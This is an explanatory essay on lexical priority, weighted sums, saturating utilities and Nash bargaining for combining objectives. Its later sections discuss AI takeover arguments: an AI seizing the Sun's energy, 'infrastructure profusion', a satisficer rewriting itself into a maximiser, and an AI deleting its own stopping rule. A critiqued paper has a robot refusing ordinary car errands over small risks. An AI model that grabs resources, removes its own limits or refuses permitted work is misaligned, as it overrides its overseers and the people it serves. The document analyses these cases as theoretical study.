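The weights of 0.99 and 0.01 give an *r* of about 0.0101. If both components run from 0 to 1 and A's values come in steps of 0.02, these weights make B a pure tie-breaker. If A can change by smaller amounts, B may also decide between options that are not tied on A, as it did when the council used the same weights and chose the detour around the wood.

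Operations researchers use this result. Bangerter, Schindl and colleagues (2026) plan the working day of repair teams at the French utility EDF in *A Column-Generation Approach for an Electricity Technician Routing and Scheduling Problem*. Their first objective is to complete as many minutes of repairs as possible, and their second is to keep costs down. They score each plan by multiplying the minutes by a large number *M* and subtracting the cost. To find *M*, they divide an upper bound on the possible rise in cost by the smallest step in repair time, and add 1. If repair times came in multiples of 15 minutes and costs could rise by at most €3,000, *M* would be 201. Fifteen more minutes of repairs would then add 3,015 to the score, more than the largest possible rise in cost could subtract.

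*Easier, but Not Easy* (2026) describes lexical valuations as a "large-gap regime" of additive ones, with values like 8, 4, 2 and 1, each larger than the sum of all later ones. With more objectives, the weights soon become unmanageable. Bangerter and colleagues report that earlier researchers faced this difficulty when they built crew schedules in strict order of seniority, which social choice theorists call a serial dictatorship. If each crew member's satisfaction is a whole number from 0 to 9, we can write the scores as the digits of one long number, with the most senior person's digit first. For a hundred people, the top weight is 10 to the power 99. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 digits, so rounding would erase the scores of everyone after about the sixteenth person.

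Even with two objectives, a large *M* can cause rounding errors and slow down the calculations. The alternative is to maximise repair time first, then minimise cost while requiring at least that much repair time. In tests on EDF's data, the sequential version of the new algorithm found the best-known solution more often than the version with *M*.

A weighted sum can select the same option as lexical priority even when A varies continuously. Sherali and Soyster's *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983) contains the result for linear programming, where all objectives and constraints are linear. The feasible set then has flat sides and finitely many corners, and if it is bounded, some corner always maximises the weighted sum. We can therefore take *d* to be the gap between A's best value at a corner and its next-best value. Suppose the corners of the frontier are (1,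 0), (0.9, 0.5) and (0, 1). Here *d* is 0.1 and *R* is 1, so any *r* below 0.1 selects (1, 0). Any *r* below 0.2 also does, because moving to the next corner lowers A by 0.1 and raises B by 0.5. The weighted sum can still rank other options differently from lexical priority. At *r* = 0.05, it ranks (0.9, 0.5) above (0.91, 0), even though the latter has more of A.

This fails when the frontier curves smoothly away from A's best point, like the quarter-circle that square-root utilities produce. Near that point, raising B's utility from 0 to a small amount *b* lowers A's utility by only about *b*²/2. The weighted gain, *rb*, exceeds this loss when *b* is below about 2*r*. B therefore gets positive utility for any positive *r*, however small, whereas a lexical ordering would leave B at 0.

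The difference shrinks as *r* does. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) proves this for a consumer who also attaches a small weight to her trading relationships. As that weight approaches zero, any limit of her best choices is an option she would choose if her relationships only broke ties. The proof holds other people's behaviour fixed. It does not extend to the equilibrium of a whole economy, because a lexical agent's best choice can jump when other people's choices change slightly.

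### The problem of risk

Under risk, there is no minimum gap *d* between expected values of A. Suppose the ambulance service can either answer 20 calls for certain, or save £500 by accepting a 10% chance of missing one of them, which lowers the expected number of calls to 19.9. At *r* = 0.001, the weighted sum favours saving the money, by 20.4 to 20, although with the same weight it never gave up a call to save money when the outcomes were certain. An agent who gives lexical priority to the expected number of calls would spend the £500, even to reduce the risk by one in a billion.

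Under lexical priority, the second objective only breaks ties on the first. Almost any two acts differ slightly in their chance of success on the first objective, so the second rarely affects the choice. For example, someone who gives her own survival lexical priority over enjoyment could never cross a road to buy an ice cream, because crossing slightly raises her risk of death.

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise the problem for moral theories with absolute prohibitions. In their example, a skier is about to cause several deaths, and we can prevent the deaths only by killing him, but we don't know whether he is endangering people on purpose. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the argument to all views on which some reasons outweigh any quantity of a lesser good. He asks how likely an act must be to violate the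 higher reason before that reason takes precedence.

A court that must never knowingly punish an innocent person can never convict anyone if any chance of innocence above zero triggers the prohibition. If only certainty triggers it, the prohibition almost never applies. The alternative is a threshold, such as a 10% risk, above which no benefit can justify the act. But two acts that each carry a risk below the threshold can together carry a risk above it.

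Huemer illustrates this with a donor who thinks a new artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of help for poor people whose lives are barely worth living. She has $20,000, and two struggling artists need $10,000 each. Suppose the threshold is 10% and each artist has an independent 9% chance of producing a masterpiece. Each gift on its own is below the threshold, so the money should go to the poor. Together, the gifts have about a 17% chance of producing at least one masterpiece, so the donor should support both artists. Each gift is therefore wrong whether or not she makes the other, but making both is right. With prohibitions, the same reasoning makes two permissible acts impermissible together.

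One could reply that the threshold applies to the whole sequence of acts. Huemer thinks this makes criminal justice impossible in a large society. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold, they will almost certainly convict someone innocent over millions of trials. If we instead apply the threshold to each juror's own sequence of decisions, the standard of proof in a trial depends on how many juries the jurors have sat on before.

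One could also limit the risk to each individual. Huemer objects that a 10% limit would forbid shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, but would allow destroying one of ten enemy cities, chosen at random, since each resident faces a risk of only 10%.

His own solution gives the higher reason a large but finite weight *W*, so that a chance *p* of violating it counts for *pW*. The result is again a weighted sum. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach defends theories with absolute constraints. He argues that critics have failed to distinguish different types of these theories, and proves both possibility and impossibility results about them.

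The problem also affects Rawls's condition. A government can nearly always make the basic liberties slightly more secure by spending another pound on courts or election monitors. If liberty is fully satisfied only when no further improvement is possible, his second principle almost never applies. He therefore needs some standard of sufficient protection, which is harder to justify without the balancing he wanted to avoid.

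### Thresholds and slack

Designers usually repair a lexical ordering in one of two ways. With a *threshold*, the agent improves the first objective until it reaches a fixed level, then ignores further gains in it. With *slack*, the agent keeps every option within some tolerance of the best one on the first objective, then uses the second objective to choose among them. We can compare them by adding a longer detour to the council's choice of road. The values for travel time and the wood are (1.00, 0) for the direct route, (0.995, 0.9) for the slight detour and (0.988, 1.00) for the long detour.

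| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Strict priority for travel time | Direct route |
| Slack of 0.01 on travel time | Slight detour |
| Threshold of 0.98 for travel time | Long detour |
| Weighted sum, 0.99 and 0.01 | Slight detour |

A threshold protects an absolute level of the first objective, while slack protects a level relative to the best available. Suppose bad ground halves the travel-time value of every route. No route reaches 0.98, so under the threshold the council again takes the direct route, which does nothing for the wood. But all three routes are now within 0.01 of the best, so with slack the council takes the long detour.

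Slack can make pairwise comparisons cyclic. Among the original routes, the slight detour beats the direct route, and the long detour beats the slight one, because each pair is within 0.01 on travel time. But the direct route beats the long detour, because they differ by 0.012. This cycle violates expected utility theory. Measuring the slack from the best available option avoids the cycle, but then closing the direct route makes the council switch from the slight detour to the long one, even though it wasn't going to choose the direct route.

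In *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023) fit a threshold rule and a weighted sum to three datasets of human driving. In one of their examples, a driver wants to turn right while an oncoming car speeds up. Waiting has a safety value of 0.5 and a progress value of 0.1, while turning has values of −0.9 and 1. If the driver waits, that choice alone doesn't reveal whether safety has priority. She may have a safety threshold of 0, which turning fails to reach, or she may be using a weighted sum with a weight of at least 0.39 on safety.

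The threshold formula also departs from a true lexical ordering. It scores an act by its safety value if that value is no higher than the threshold, and by its progress value otherwise, and compares these scores directly. With a threshold of 0.6, an act with a safety value of 0.5 scores 0.5. A safer act, with values of 0.7 for safety and 0.1 for progress, scores only 0.1 and loses. Preserving the priority of safety requires ranking every act that passes the threshold above every act that fails it.

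### Lexically ordered agents

Exact ties are rare for an agent that learns from noisy experience. *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier* (2026) gives two examples in which the data needed to find the lexically best option depends only on the gap in the first objective and grows with the inverse square of that gap. If the gap is ten times smaller, the agent needs a hundred times as much data. Some slack, which lets the agent treat nearly equal options as tied, therefore keeps it from spending most of its effort on differences that hardly matter.

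Zoltán Gábor and colleagues proposed a lexical learning algorithm in 1998. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of one of their own algorithms, with the tolerance set to zero. In 2015, Kyle Wray and colleagues combined slack with priorities that depend on the situation. A car might put speed first when its driver is alert, and roads where it can drive itself first when the driver is tired. Pursuing the lower objective can then use up the slack in every situation, and in some situations that objective ranks first.

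In Skalse and colleagues' algorithm, the agent estimates the long-run value of each action for every objective. It discards actions that fall more than a tolerance τ below the best on the first objective, then does the same with the remaining actions on the next objective. They prove that the agent eventually learns a lexically optimal policy if τ is positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions. This difference plays the same role as *d*, and designers generally can't know it in advance. For a larger τ, the long-run loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step into the future. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss can reach 1, a hundred times the tolerance, because small losses at each step add up, much as small risks do in Huemer's trials.

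A second family of algorithms uses a weighted sum whose weights change during training. If safety falls more than the tolerance below its best level so far, the algorithm raises the weight on it until safety recovers. This removes the need to find one fixed weight that works everywhere.

Skalse and colleagues tested their algorithms on three tasks with a safety objective, and the results were mixed. On a grid with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the agent 10% of the time, one lexical algorithm was the safest of all those tested but never earned any reward. The problem of risk may explain this, since approaching the goal may always have added a little danger. Two other lexical algorithms were about as safe as the better conventional ones and earned the most reward. In a simulated road junction with dense traffic, every algorithm had about as many collisions as a driver acting at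 random, but the lexical ones still learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues say that the algorithms "fail gracefully" here. A designer who put safety first may disagree, since the algorithms got better at reaching the destination but not at avoiding collisions.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes a hierarchy for AI systems in which moral requirements such as honesty and harmlessness rank above users' instructions. Under this hierarchy, a robot might refuse to fetch coffee by car because doing so would violate the requirement not to kill. The refusal makes sense if the robot knows that the car will hit someone, but if the ordinary risk of driving is enough reason to refuse, the robot will never fetch anything by car. The paper acknowledges that lexical constraints are much harder to apply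 when instructions are vague and outcomes uncertain, and relies on surrounding infrastructure to bring the system into a safe state. But stopping can also be dangerous, for instance on a motorway, so the designers would still have to decide how much risk counts as safe.

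## Saturating utilities

Under a lexical ordering, a lower objective affects the choice only when the higher ones can gain nothing more. Many people expect a weighted sum to work similarly but less strictly. They expect an agent to serve the aims it cares about most first, and to start spending on even a slight concern once those aims are nearly satisfied. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, a forum essay on how agents value resources, guesses that something like this happens to people, with altruism becoming the dominant term in their preferences as their immediate surroundings approach the best they can be.

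This expectation is right for some utility curves and badly wrong for others. The utility of a *saturating* component approaches a ceiling as the agent devotes more resources to it, while the utility of an *open-ended* component keeps rising without limit.

### Spending each unit where it adds most

An agent that maximises a weighted sum can divide its budget into small slices and give each one in turn to the component with the highest marginal value (weight times slope). When the budget runs out, no component that got nothing has a higher marginal value than one that got something, because otherwise the agent could raise the total by moving a slice.

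This procedure finds the best division if marginal values never rise with spending. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* gives a general reason to expect them to fall: an agent does the best available thing first, and the best things run out. But marginal values can also rise. A footbridge, for example, is useless until it is finished, so the first slice of spending on it has no marginal value. An agent that looks only at the next slice never starts building, even if the finished bridge would be worth more than anything else it could buy. To find the best division in such cases, the agent has to compare whole plans.

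Utility curves that steepen as a component gets more resources cause a related problem. Suppose A and B have weights of 0.5 each, and the utility of each is the square of what it gets. Splitting one unit evenly scores 0.25, while giving it all to either component scores 0.5. According to the essay, in an agent with several such drives, one will tend to outgrow the others. A small component therefore has little chance of getting resources unless the curves of the larger ones flatten.

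### When the large objective levels off

Suppose objective A has a weight of 0.99 and a utility of 1 − e^(−*a*/*S*), where *a* is the amount of resources A receives and *S* sets how quickly its utility approaches the ceiling of 1. With *S* = 0.1, A reaches 63% of the ceiling at *a* = 0.1 and 95% at *a* = 0.3. Objective B has a weight of 0.01 and gains one unit of utility for each unit of resources, without limit.

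A's marginal value is (0.99/*S*)e^(−*a*/*S*), which starts at 9.9 and falls. B's is always 0.01. The two are equal when

a = S ln(0.99 / (0.01 S)) ≈ 0.69.

B gets nothing from a budget below 0.69. At 0.69, A has reached 99.9% of its ceiling, and everything above that goes to B. B therefore gets 0.31 of a budget of 1 and 9.31 of a budget of 10. When both utilities were linear, the same weights gave B nothing out of a thousand units.

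Lowering B's weight raises its threshold only slightly. Each tenfold cut adds *S* times the logarithm of 10, or about 0.23, so even a component with a weight of one in a trillion gets everything beyond the first 3 units.

This result owes a lot to the exponential curve, which approaches its ceiling very fast. A's utility could instead be *a*/(*a* + *S*), which also approaches 1 but more slowly, or it could rise in a straight line and stop dead at 1 when A has received 0.1. The table shows how large the budget must be before B gets anything:

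| A's utility (*S* = 0.1) | B's weight 0.01 | B's weight 10⁻⁶ | B's weight 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line up to a ceiling | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Exponential | 0.69 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Ratio, *a*/(*a* + *S*) | 3.0 | 316 | 316,000 |

With the ratio curve, the threshold grows with the inverse square root of B's weight. An agent with a budget of 10 would give B about 7 units at a weight of 0.01 and nothing at a weight of one in a million. We therefore can't predict much about B's share from the fact that A has a ceiling unless we also know how A approaches it.

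The calculation also treats all units of the resource as interchangeable. If B can use only one field, an agent that spends slice by slice may build on that field to serve A before it gets to B. An agent that plans the whole division in advance would build elsewhere if other land is nearly as good for A.

### One open-ended rival

Suppose the agent has a third objective, C, which is linear like B but has a weight of 0.02, and A's weight drops to 0.97 to make room. A still gets the first part of the budget. Once A has received about 0.62, its marginal value has fallen to 0.02, the same as C's, and C gets the rest. B never gets anything because its marginal value is 0.01 at every budget. C gets 9.38 out of a budget of 10, and all but 0.62 out of a budget of a million.

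A's saturation has freed resources without helping B. C can have this effect without a larger weight: at a weight of 0.001, it would still receive everything if it turned each unit of resources into 20 times as much utility.

B does slightly better if the first amounts spent on it are especially valuable. If B's utility is the square root of what it gets, the agent spends 0.0625 on B before B's marginal value falls to 0.02. But B gets the same 0.0625 whether the budget is 10 or a million.

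Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) applies similar reasoning in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, where he asks why an AI far more capable than humans would want all of the Sun's energy instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. He supposes that training gives the AI an uncontrolled utility function "with a hundred pieces". He thinks at least one piece probably covers enough of the world that the AI "can always do a little better by expending one more erg of energy". That is enough to make the AI want to enclose the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell that captures all its light. He expects such a piece because he considers a utility function over the whole world simpler than one with extra machinery to limit it in space, time and effort.

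When there are many pieces, at least one may well be open-ended even if each is unlikely to be. If each of a hundred pieces had an independent 5% chance of being open-ended, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one was. At 1% each, the chance would be 63%. Nobody knows the real chances, and the pieces may not be independent, since one training process produces them all.

Yudkowsky's argument is about how much the agent uses, not how it divides resources among the pieces. If ninety-nine pieces saturate and one doesn't, the open-ended piece ends up with nearly all the resources. The other ninety-nine may still be close to their ceilings, because the first resources they receive can have higher marginal value. The argument also depends on no other piece losing more from the expansion than the open-ended piece gains. A piece that favoured leaving the Sun alone could prevent the expansion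 if its weight were large enough.

### A small objective that costs little

An open-ended component can therefore leave room for a small one that is cheap to satisfy. Suppose A is linear, with a utility of 1 if it gets the whole budget of 1, and B's utility is 1 − e^(−*b*/*s*), where *b* is the amount spent on B and *s* is tiny. If B's weight is *w*, its first slice has a marginal value of *w*/*s*, while A's marginal value is always 1 − *w*. B gets something only if

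w > s(1 − w),

which for small numbers means that *w* must exceed *s*. In other words, B's share of the weight must be larger than the share of the budget that it takes to bring B most of the way to its ceiling. If B passes this test, the agent spends *s* ln(*w*/(*s*(1 − *w*))) on it, and B falls short of its ceiling by about *s*/*w*.

Let *s* be one billionth, about twice the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth by Yudkowsky's figure:

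| B's weight | Share of the budget spent on B | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 0 | 0 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 50% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 90% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 99.9% |
| 10⁻² | 16 × 10⁻⁹ | Over 99.9999% |

With a weight of one in a million, B reaches 99.9% of its maximum using about seven billionths of the budget, but with a weight of one in a trillion, it gets nothing. At that lower weight, the same spending would reduce A's utility by seven billionths, which is about seven thousand times the most that B could add to the total.

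As its weight rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸, B goes from nothing to 90%. To predict the outcome near this threshold, we would need to know both the weight and the cost to within a factor of ten, which is hard when both are so small. Lowering B's cost helps B here, but a larger budget doesn't, because A's marginal value never falls.

The family with £1,000 a month can keep the food bank's freezer running for £10, or 1% of its budget. If the family's comfort rises linearly with spending, a 1% weight on the freezer is just enough for the family to pay. If the family aims to cover £5,000 of groceries and every pound towards that counts equally, it gives the food bank nothing at the same weight.

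### Paying for certainty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI could acquire resources without limit even if its goal were to make just 32 paperclips, so that a thirty-third would add nothing. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* quotes the passage. The AI can never be certain that it has made 32 paperclips to specification, so it could keep using more resources to test them. Each test adds less than the last, but the AI would go on "so long as there were no alternative action with a higher expected utility". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, calls the result *infrastructure profusion*, in which an AI pursuing an apparently modest goal turns most resources into infrastructure at our expense.

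Bostrom's condition about alternative actions is crucial for an agent with more than one goal. Suppose the AI begins with a 10% chance of having miscounted, and each inspection cuts the remaining chance tenfold. It gives B a weight of 0.01, and using the resources for one inspection on B instead would raise B's utility by a millionth, adding 10⁻⁸ to the total. The seventh inspection adds about 9 × 10⁻⁸, and the eighth would add about 9 × 10⁻⁹, so the AI stops after seven and devotes the remaining resources to B. If B's weight were one in a trillion, it would stop after seventeen. If B's weight were zero and the AI had no other use for its resources, it would never stop.

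The chance of success in this example follows the exponential curve, but doubt may be harder to remove. If each halving of the remaining doubt takes twice as many resources as the one before, the chance of success follows the ratio curve, and the agent may use an enormous amount before B gets anything. In both cases, the agent eventually stops checking and turns to B, provided that the budget is large enough and B can still gain from more resources. If B is also a task with an end, such as making 32 staples, the agent just divides its resources between checking the two tasks.

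Several replies to the puzzle in effect add a competing component to the AI's utility function. One commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* would penalize the AI for the resources it uses and apply the same penalty to any agents it builds to act for it. Another would give it the goal of making 32 paperclips and halting as quickly as possible, so that it stops when halting is worth more than further certainty. *Superintelligence 12* suggests that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil should also give an AI less reason to build infrastructure.

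A designer could instead tell the AI to stop once it is, say, 99% confident of success. According to the puzzle's own solution, the AI wouldn't need to keep checking whether it was really that confident, because the rule stops it once it is, even if it doesn't know that it is. Commenters raise a harder problem, which is that an AI able to rewrite its own code may remove the rule because doing so would raise its chance of success.

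### Targets and satisficing

Stopping rules of this kind have a long history outside AI. The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Operations researchers use a related method called *goal programming*, which sets a target for each objective and minimises the weighted sum of the shortfalls.

Suppose the family sets targets of £850 for its own comfort and £200 for the food bank, with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 on each pound of shortfall. The first £850 goes to comfort and the remaining £150 to the food bank, which ends up £50 short. Cutting the food bank's weight to 0.0001 doesn't change this split, but raising the comfort target to £1,000 leaves the food bank with nothing. The targets largely determine the split, as weights do under other rules, so what an objective with a small weight receives depends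 on whether someone is willing to set a level of comfort beyond which further gains don't count.

A target for the total gives less protection. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01 and a target of 0.95, an agent can succeed by bringing A to 0.96 and ignoring B. It has no reason to prefer one option that meets the target over another, so how B fares depends on how the agent chooses among them. Separate targets avoid this. A reply in the discussion under Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) merges two targets into one by requiring the smaller of the two surpluses to be positive. The agent then can't make up for a shortfall in B with a surplus in A, however small B's weight.

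Armstrong argues that satisficing is unstable in an agent that can modify itself. His satisficer only needs its expected utility to reach a set level. If its utility is the number of paperclips and the level is 9, it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. Expected utility is at least as high in a world with a maximiser of the same utility as in a world with the satisficer, because the maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. A satisficer with a complicated task ahead can therefore reach its target by the simple step of turning itself into a maximiser.

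A commenter illustrates this with Sally, a satisficer on a game show whose target is 9 paperclips. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes on to the next round, where she can take 9 or hold out for 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10, which would raise her expected total to 9, so she has a reason to rewrite herself before the coin lands. She may not need to if she can choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it, but she would then already be behaving like a maximiser, which is close to what Armstrong feared.

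Other commenters object that the limit belongs inside the utility function. If paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing to Sally, both strategies give her an expected utility of 8.5, and she gains nothing by rewriting herself. An agent that needs only an expected total of 9 would settle for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is 10, but an agent with the cap inside its utility function would find the same gamble almost worthless. Armstrong replies that an agent with such a cap is a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and that the remaining disagreement is about words.

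The choice between these designs can determine whether a component with a small weight, B, gets anything. Suppose A's utility is linear and only a stopping rule keeps the agent from pursuing A further. If the agent removes the rule, it maximises the original weighted sum, and B may get nothing. If A's utility itself levels off, B keeps its share even when the agent becomes a better maximiser, because the utility curve doesn't change.

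Yudkowsky adds that a lazy agent might build a successor that isn't lazy, if that took the least effort. An agent that maximises a sum with a saturating A has some protection against this, because once A has saturated, a successor that pursued A without limit would use resources that would add more to the sum through B. The protection works only if the agent has B in its utility function and foresees what the successor would do. Neither Armstrong's argument nor Yudkowsky's shows which design training would produce.

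### Which views of value have a ceiling

When the components are moral views, whether one of them saturates depends on what it counts as valuable. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, sort views by how the greatest achievable value grows with resources. A view is *bounded* if no possible world can exceed some fixed amount of positive value. They ask how easily humanity could reach a future at least half as good as the best feasible one, but their classification also shows which views would ever leave resources for others:

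| View of value | What happens as resources grow |
|---|---|
| Unbounded and linear | Value keeps rising in proportion |
| Bounded for the universe as a whole | Value rises almost in proportion, since humanity affects only a tiny part |
| Bounded for the difference humanity makes, with a very high ceiling | Value rises almost in proportion |
| The same with a low ceiling, goods and bads counted separately | Goods level off, but small amounts of bad still matter |
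| The same with a low ceiling, bads subtracted from goods first | Value levels off |

They set aside two other kinds of unbounded view, on which value grows faster or slower than linearly with resources, as less plausible than the alternatives.

On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed *common-sense utopia*, in which a hundred billion people live free and happy lives within our solar system. Many people find this conclusion fanatical. A ceiling on value can avoid it, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think most ceilings are too far away to matter. If the universe contains vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity can move its total value only a little way along the curve, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. Raising *S* from 0.1 to 10 has the same effect in the example with A and B. Over a whole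 budget of 1, A's marginal value then falls only from 0.099 to 0.090, which is still nine times B's.

Views with a low ceiling on humanity's own contribution level off, but their ranking of options depends on how bads such as suffering are counted. Compare 10 units of good and 1 of bad with 5 units of good and no bad. Suppose *x* units of good have a value of 1 − e^(−*x*/2), and *x* units of bad have the negative of that value. If goods and bads are valued separately, the first option scores 0.99 − 0.39 = 0.60 and the second 0.92. If the bad is subtracted from the good before the formula is applied, the first option has 9 net units and scores 0.99, so it wins.

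Counting goods and bads separately produces a shift like the one from A to B. As the goods approach their ceiling, another unit of good adds almost nothing, and removing bads becomes the best use of resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a civilisation spread across all reachable stars. If the common-sense utopia is halfway to the ceiling for goods, and bads count symmetrically, one star system's worth of bads is enough to keep the whole civilisation below half of the best achievable value.

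If bads have a limit too, more suffering would make almost no difference to the total in a world already full of it, so the view could recommend adding any amount of suffering for the sake of a few goods. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this as a reason to reject any meaningful lower limit. If bads are instead subtracted from goods before the limit is applied, a future with a million galaxies of bads, a million galaxies of goods that exactly offset them, and one common-sense utopia around a single star would count as mostly great. They also object that any view with a ceiling on the difference humanity makes can prefer an option that is no more likely than another to reach any given level of total goodness, and less likely to reach some levels. They conclude that value levels off easily only on a narrow and rather implausible set of views.

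If they are right, a small component that can gain only if the dominant moral view saturates will usually get nothing. A small component has better prospects when the dominant view is linear and its own ceiling is low, because it may then take few resources to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of galaxies that humanity could affect at 20 billion, so giving up the Milky Way would reduce the achievable value on a linear view by about one part in 20 billion. In one of their illustrations, the common-sense utopia achieves 80% of the best feasible value on a bounded view. If extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1 on both views, a scale they call arbitrary, the bounded view needs a weight of only about one in 16 billion to secure a whole galaxy for its utopia. But if the bounded view counts goods and bads separately, what happens in the other galaxies also matters.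 A single star system's worth of suffering there could cancel most of the bounded view's gain.

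## Proportional and bargaining rules

A weighted sum may give a small-weight component nothing, however often the choice recurs, unless the larger components level off or satisfying the small one requires giving up very little. Proportional rules are meant to give each component influence in proportion to its weight, so that a component with 1% of the weight controls about 1% of the outcome.

### Why influence might follow weight

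Suppose a hundred colleagues each pay £10 a month into a charity fund. Ninety-nine want to support a cat shelter, and one wants to support a library. If each cares only about how much her favourite cause gets, the sum of their utilities is highest when the shelter gets all £1,000. The library's supporter would then do better to leave the fund and give her £10 directly. A rule that gives the library £10 removes this reason to leave, and the other ninety-nine still direct all the money they paid in.

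Many people find a similar split attractive when one person is uncertain between moral views. According to Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, giving each charity a share that matches their credence in the moral theories recommending it. They add that no earlier account of moral uncertainty supported the practice.

Proportional rules are also less sensitive to errors in estimating relative productivity. In the linear example, the weighted sum gave B nothing when B was 98 times as productive as A, and everything at 100 times. Few people could estimate such a ratio to within 2%. A proportional rule gives B 1% in both cases, so it doesn't require the estimate.

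A defender of the weighted sum can reply that the ratio should matter. If a pound does a thousand times as much good at B, an agent that gives B only 1% is wasting most of its money. This reply is strong when we can measure both kinds of good on one scale, but much weaker otherwise.

### The weighted Nash product

The best-known rule of this kind comes from a 1950 paper on bargaining by the mathematician John Nash. Its *fallback point* gives the utility that each party would have if they failed to agree. If d_A and d_B are the fallback utilities, the *weighted Nash product* for our two components is

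(u_A − d_A)^0.99 × (u_B − d_B)^0.01,

and the agent picks the option that maximises it, among those that leave neither component below its fallback.

Nash derived the version with equal weights from four axioms:

- Changing the unit or the zero point of anyone's utility doesn't change the choice.
- No other feasible option is better for one party and at least as good for the rest.
- If the feasible set and the fallback treat the parties alike, they gain equally.
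- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the choice, provided that the fallback stays the same.

The proof for two parties starts from a convex feasible set, because Nash lets the parties use lotteries. We can choose the scales so that the fallback is (0, 0) and the option with the highest product is (1, 1). No feasible option lies above the line on which the two utilities add up to 2, because moving slightly from (1, 1) towards such an option would raise the product. We can then add options until the set is symmetric, with that line as its upper edge. The second and third axioms require (1, 1) to be chosen from this larger set, and the fourth requires it to remain the choice when we remove the added options.

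The weighted version drops the symmetry axiom, so the weights must come from elsewhere, such as credences or financial contributions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that splitting a moral theory into two identical copies that share its credence doesn't change the result, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. If A and B have linear utilities and a fallback of zero, the agent maximises 0.99 ln(1 − *x*) + 0.01 ln(*x*), so B gets 1% of the resource, whereas the ordinary weighted sum gives it nothing. Square-root utilities halve both terms, so B still gets 1%, compared with 0.01% under the ordinary weighted sum.

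The difference is clearest when B has a tiny weight and needs very little of the budget. Suppose B's benefit grows linearly until it has one billionth of the budget, and more than that doesn't help it. A's benefit grows linearly with its share of the budget, and A would get nothing at the fallback.

| B's weight | Share of B's needs met by the weighted sum | Share met by the Nash product |
|---|---|---|
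| 10⁻¹² | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 | 10% |
| 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 | 50% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 100% | 100% |

At a weight of 10⁻¹², the product gives B 10⁻¹² of the budget, a thousandth of what it needs. Once B's weight exceeds its cost, both rules fund it in full. The product therefore helps B only when B's weight is too small for the weighted sum to fund it, and even then it may not help much.

If B is worth something only when complete, the agent can fund it in full with a probability of 0.1%. An agent that can't use lotteries would complete B even if this took 99% of the budget and B's weight were one in a trillion, because ignoring B makes the product zero. The proportional result depends on being able to divide the resource or randomise.

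### Random dictatorship and fair shares

*Random dictatorship* is a simpler way to make influence follow weight. It picks one component by lottery, with each component's chance equal to its weight, and chooses the option that scores highest on that component. B then has a 1% chance of getting the whole unit. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that when two theories disagree about two options, and the fallback gives each theory its worst option, the weighted Nash product chooses the same lottery.

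Random dictatorship can be wasteful when there are options besides A's and B's favourites. With square-root utilities, the lottery gives A and B expected utilities of 0.99 and 0.01, while dividing the unit 99 to 1 gives them about 0.995 and 0.1. A compromise option can also improve on the lottery. If the options are (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), maximising the Nash product gives the compromise a 3.3% chance and A's favourite the rest. Compared with random dictatorship, this leaves A's expected utility at 0.99 and raises B's from 0.01 to 0.023.

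In *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2005) studied groups in which each member either likes or dislikes each outcome. The group can mix outcomes by dividing time or by using a lottery, and a member's utility is the total share of the outcomes she likes. They proved that no rule can guarantee each of *n* members a utility of at least 1/*n* while also being efficient and *strategyproof*, which means that nobody can gain by misreporting what she likes.

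Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, call the 1/*n* guarantee *individual fair share*. They also define *unanimous fair share*, which gives a group with identical preferences a utility at least equal to its share of the members. If 10% of a club can only come on Tuesdays, at least 10% of the meetings must be on Tuesdays. They compare several rules:

| Rule | Efficient | Unanimous fair share | Strategyproof |
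|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: use only the outcomes that most members like | Yes | No | Yes |
| Egalitarian: raise the lowest utility as far as possible, then the next lowest | Yes | No | No |
| Conditional utilitarian: each member assigns 1/*n* to the most popular outcomes she likes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nash product | Yes | Yes | No |

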